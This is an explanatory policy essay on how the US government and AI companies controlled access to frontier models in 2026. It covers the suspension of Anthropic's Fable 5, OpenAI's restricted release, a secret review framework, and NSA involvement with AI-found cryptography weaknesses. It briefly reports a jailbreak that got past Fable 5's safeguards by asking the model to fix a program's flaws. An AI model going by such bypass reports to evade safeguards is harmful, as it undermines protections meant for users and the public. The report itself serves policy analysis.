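Until June 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That month the US government arranged to examine new models before other outsiders could, made Anthropic withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit a third to approved customers. The companies still have much power over their users, and anyone who loses access has few ways to challenge a company or the government.

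### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The process began on 2 June, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Officials may not use this part of the order as authority to require a licence, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

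The government has 30 days to review a model before the partners get access. If it uses all 30, defenders could lose one of the four to seven months they have had before attackers could download a comparable model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order. Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company turned both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

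An export control had thus taken a product away from Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that does so could block fewer users under the next order, but it would have to collect more personal data.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, would at first go to only about 20 customers. Hours later Anthropic said it could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s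 return*). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

OpenAI had to wait until about 8 July for approval of a general release. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's evaluators at CAISI tested the model, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over which customers OpenAI gave access. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests it only kept officials informed. But The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. The Bloomberg account is probably more accurate, because the government has since listed messages to AI companies naming the partners it had cleared, the earliest dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

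OpenAI did object. It said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to a general release. Cooperating was sensible for a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best models, but it also makes OpenAI's next objection easier to ignore, because officials now know the company will comply anyway.

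### What the government knew

Lutnick's letter cited national security and "emerging and foundational technologies", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the threat. The company understood the cause to be the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Officials had been uneasy since April, when Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had basically told Washington that the company had created a cyber weapon. Sacks said there was "some truth" to this.

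A cautious official could make a reasonable case from these facts for acting before a full analysis, because waiting might have meant acting too late. Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without safeguards, so a way around them mattered more than it would for a weaker model. Anthropic also admitted that probably no developer could yet stop every jailbreak, and that someone would eventually find one that worked across a wide range of requests.

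But the evidence Anthropic had seen was thin. The government had described the jailbreak only verbally. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, new releases would practically stop.

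Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and a former head of security at Facebook, went further, telling reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had any factual basis. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Stamos had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also present.

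The remark about the industry is one person's impression, and Stamos works for an AI security company. The comparison with other models is much stronger evidence, and it is consistent with Anthropic's own tests. Still, "no factual basis" is an overstatement, because someone had got past a safeguard, which Anthropic then strengthened. The government never showed that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Officials may have had classified evidence of a worse problem, but if so, nobody outside the government could weigh it.

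The order was also an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. The ban on foreigners would have stopped the American only because Anthropic shut everyone out.

### Whether the voluntary framework is a licence

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, after making the argument at greater length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but the ban on Anthropic's models showed every other developer what might happen to a company that displeased the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI dropped its planned open launch. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day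 OpenAI announced its limited release.

Licensing laws normally require permission and punish anyone who goes ahead without it, but the June order does neither. Even so, OpenAI showed officials its model, limited the release at their request, answered their questions and waited for approval, roughly as a licence applicant would. The evidence covers only two companies in one month, before the framework was finished. Nobody will know how voluntary the framework is until a developer declines to take part and the government either allows the release or finds a way to stop it.

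Officials finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Mitchell reported some of its contents, citing people who had attended briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the government's review, only a few employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it. These logs are a useful check on the reviewers if someone independent reads them.

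The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later in September the two sides reached an agreement about the documents, but the government then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

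The government's letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- The record that the government cites for its legal authority is a draft of an executive order from 24 May.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners the government had cleared for early access to a model.

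These messages continued for more than two months after OpenAI's general release, so approval of individual customers was more than a stopgap for one model. As of early November, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government may withhold it.

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. Thieves could use a list of partners with early access to choose which accounts to steal, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could build a model that stayed just below it. But neither reason justifies keeping the whole framework secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. Officials could publish what they ask of developers, how long a review may last, and the number of partners by country and industry, without naming the partners.

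European law shows that a government can examine models under public rules. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Act sets out when the European Commission's AI Office may demand information about a general-purpose model or evaluate it. RUSI objects that in the American system, officials decide before release, using criteria no outsider can see.

Other critics think the system is too weak. An article in Just Security argues that the government laid good foundations for reviewing dangerous models, especially by building its own test of cyber ability, but undermined them by making the review optional. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. These critics and Conner could both support a law that requires a review of certain models and states what officials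 must prove before they delay one.

### Withheld findings about cryptography

The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December also raise the question of who should control a dangerous discovery once an AI model has made it. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

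The NSA has a better argument for secrecy here than the Commerce Department had with Fable 5. No other public model is known to supply the same findings, and replacing cryptography takes far longer than updating a web server. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced an attack on SHA-1, a widely used method of producing a short "fingerprint" of a file. The main web browsers didn't stop trusting SHA-1 certificates until around 2017, the year researchers first produced two different files with the same fingerprint.

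That history also shows a drawback of secrecy. Engineers replaced SHA-1 because they knew it was weak. If only two companies and an intelligence agency know that a system is weak, the people who maintain it have no special reason to replace it quickly. The SHA-1 attack was safe to publish because it needed far too much computing power to carry out at the time. An attack that anyone could run tomorrow would call for a long delay before publication, though the companies might still warn people to move to another system without explaining why.

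The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Suppose, hypothetically, that five other groups are looking for the same weakness, and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any month. The chance that none of them finds it within a year is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. If each has only a 1% chance a month, that rises to about 55%. A pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would not change either figure, but it would make it more likely that someone who keeps it secret will find the next weakness first.

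Goldwasser is right about the pause unless the two companies are far ahead of everyone else. If they are, their own research is the main source of new attacks that could leak, but stopping it would also delay finding out which replacement systems are sound.

The NSA is also an awkward choice of coordinator. It protects American communications but breaks into foreign ones, so it may be tempted to keep a security flaw secret for its own use, as it did with the Windows flaw. Its director decides which models the June framework covers, so one official would have influence over both the strongest models and some of their most sensitive discoveries.

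Outsiders could check some of the companies' claims without learning the attacks. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, but a simpler method might work here. Independent cryptographers could encrypt a fresh message with a suspect system, using a shortened key if the full attack is still impractical, and ask the company to decrypt it. The time and computing power required would show roughly how serious the weakness was. Foreign banks and governments, which depend on much of the same cryptography, might trust such a test more than an assurance from Washington.

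### What companies can do on their own

A company's power over access is quieter than a government's. It doesn't have to forbid anything, since it can just decline to sell.

Companies also keep discretion when they leave the terms of access vague. RUSI reports that some security researchers in company programmes did not understand what kind of access they had or how freely they could test a model. If such a researcher finds no serious flaw, they can't tell whether the model is safe or the company withheld the unsafe part, but the company can still say that outsiders tested it.

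Restricting a model can also benefit a company commercially, both by saving scarce chips and by making the product seem exclusive. RUSI describes staged release as a business model that AI companies have been consolidating since GPT-2, and suggests that giving the US government early access may help a company win contracts and keep competitors out. This doesn't prove that the safety reasons are insincere. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos held back a model that many organisations wanted, and Fable 5's safeguards annoyed paying customers. But a cautious company and a self-interested one would often do the same thing, so outsiders learn little about motives from the restriction alone.

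The secret framework has increased the largest companies' advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meetings agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company can plan a launch around a 30-day review, but a smaller one whose next model may be near the threshold has to guess whether officials will expect a review, and that uncertainty may put off investors. However, a company outside the framework has no review to pass, so exclusion could sometimes be an advantage.

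Existing customers also seem more likely to get access. The government said it withheld the names of trusted partners partly because they came from confidential customer lists. If officials choose mostly from those lists, a large bank that already buys from Anthropic or OpenAI has a route to early access, but a small water company that has never dealt with either probably doesn't, even though it may need access more.

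Foreigners are in the weakest position, since a company or the US government may refuse them access based on where they come from. It was unclear in August whether even allied governments could be trusted partners (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). RUSI expects such uncertainty to push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. American gatekeepers would then have less control over both foreign attackers and foreign defenders.

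Companies also keep records of what people ask. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with customers. The purpose is good, but officials can ask for any records a company holds. A White House office has already used customer lists, which companies compiled for business, to help decide who gets early access, and the customers on them may not have known. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing details of models and cyber threats together in federal systems would attract hackers.

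### Which limits exist

People have proposed many ways to limit gatekeepers, and some are in use, but few help a person who has just lost access.

| Limit | What exists | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Companies' rules for their cyber programmes; the powers in the EU's AI Act | Publication of the US framework |
| Independent appeal | Anthropic reviews its own refusals | A neutral body that can overrule a company or an official |
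| Outside assessors | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Audits of refused applications |
| Courts | Lawsuits over secret records and over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic | Guaranteed judicial review of any order restricting a model |
| Expiry dates | A 30-day limit on the government's early access | Temporary restrictions that Congress could end |
| Competing providers | Several closed developers, and open-weight models outside the framework | A shared standard, so that a government can't press companies one at a time |

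Publishing criteria is the easiest of these, and the others depend on it, because an appeals body or a judge needs a rule to apply. The companies have done better than the US government. Congress's researchers could not describe the government's framework in detail in July because it did not yet exist. Officials may also have reduced what the public can learn about the models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Commerce Department's evaluators were told in June to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. But the evaluators helped publish an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any halt either was temporary or did not cover every model.

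Outside assessors made progress in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations, including METR, that would work inside the company within agreed limits. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they publish and ask them to delay publication.

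These assessors can tell the public whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims, which would have been useful in the argument over Fable 5. But the assessors now in place came to examine AI risk, not to check whether companies refuse access to honest applicants.

Courts are the only remedy that can overrule the government, but their record so far is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply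 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

A government could use that reasoning against any company that keeps the ability to change or withdraw a model and then says no to an official. But selective restriction works only if developers keep that ability.

The June orders never received a similar test, at least in Anthropic's case, because the company complied and negotiated. Just after the June order, an article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a licensing scheme that had no plausible basis in law. But a request is harder to challenge than a licence, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill may prefer to settle quickly than to win a constitutional case next year. RUSI similarly argues that a company the government has already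 called a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. Protect Democracy sells no models, so it had less to lose by suing. Twelve weeks after its request, it had received a list of the documents being withheld.

Proposed laws would make courts more useful. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any scheme for licensing them. The procedures that judges impose on film censors would be an obvious model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic, one of the companies under pressure, has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based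 on technical facts.

In the Center's hypothetical example, secrecy would let the government name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, without outsiders knowing. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Requiring officials to publish the number and type of partners would make it much harder to hide.

Expiry dates would have changed little in June, since the government ended both restrictions within three weeks. It deserves credit for that, and the short duration weakens the claim that the controls amounted to tyranny. But Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that the ban would last only 19 days. With a fixed end date, its customers would have known when to expect a decision, and officials would have needed better evidence to extend the ban. The framework's 30-day limit applies only to the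 government's early access, and nothing made public stops officials from asking for more time.

Competition can protect users from a single company's mistakes, but it protected them much less from the government, which restricted both companies' newest models within the same two weeks. The shared industry standard for access that RUSI suggests would give companies a rule to cite when an official asks one of them for special treatment. However, if the largest companies wrote the standard, it might suit them better than their smaller competitors.

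Open-weight models are a check on American gatekeepers, and the government has left that check in place by exempting them. Attackers benefit from these models as much as anyone else. But if a government restricted open-weight models to stop attackers from using them, it would remove the only alternative that neither it nor a company can turn off, and the case for an independent appeal would be far stronger.
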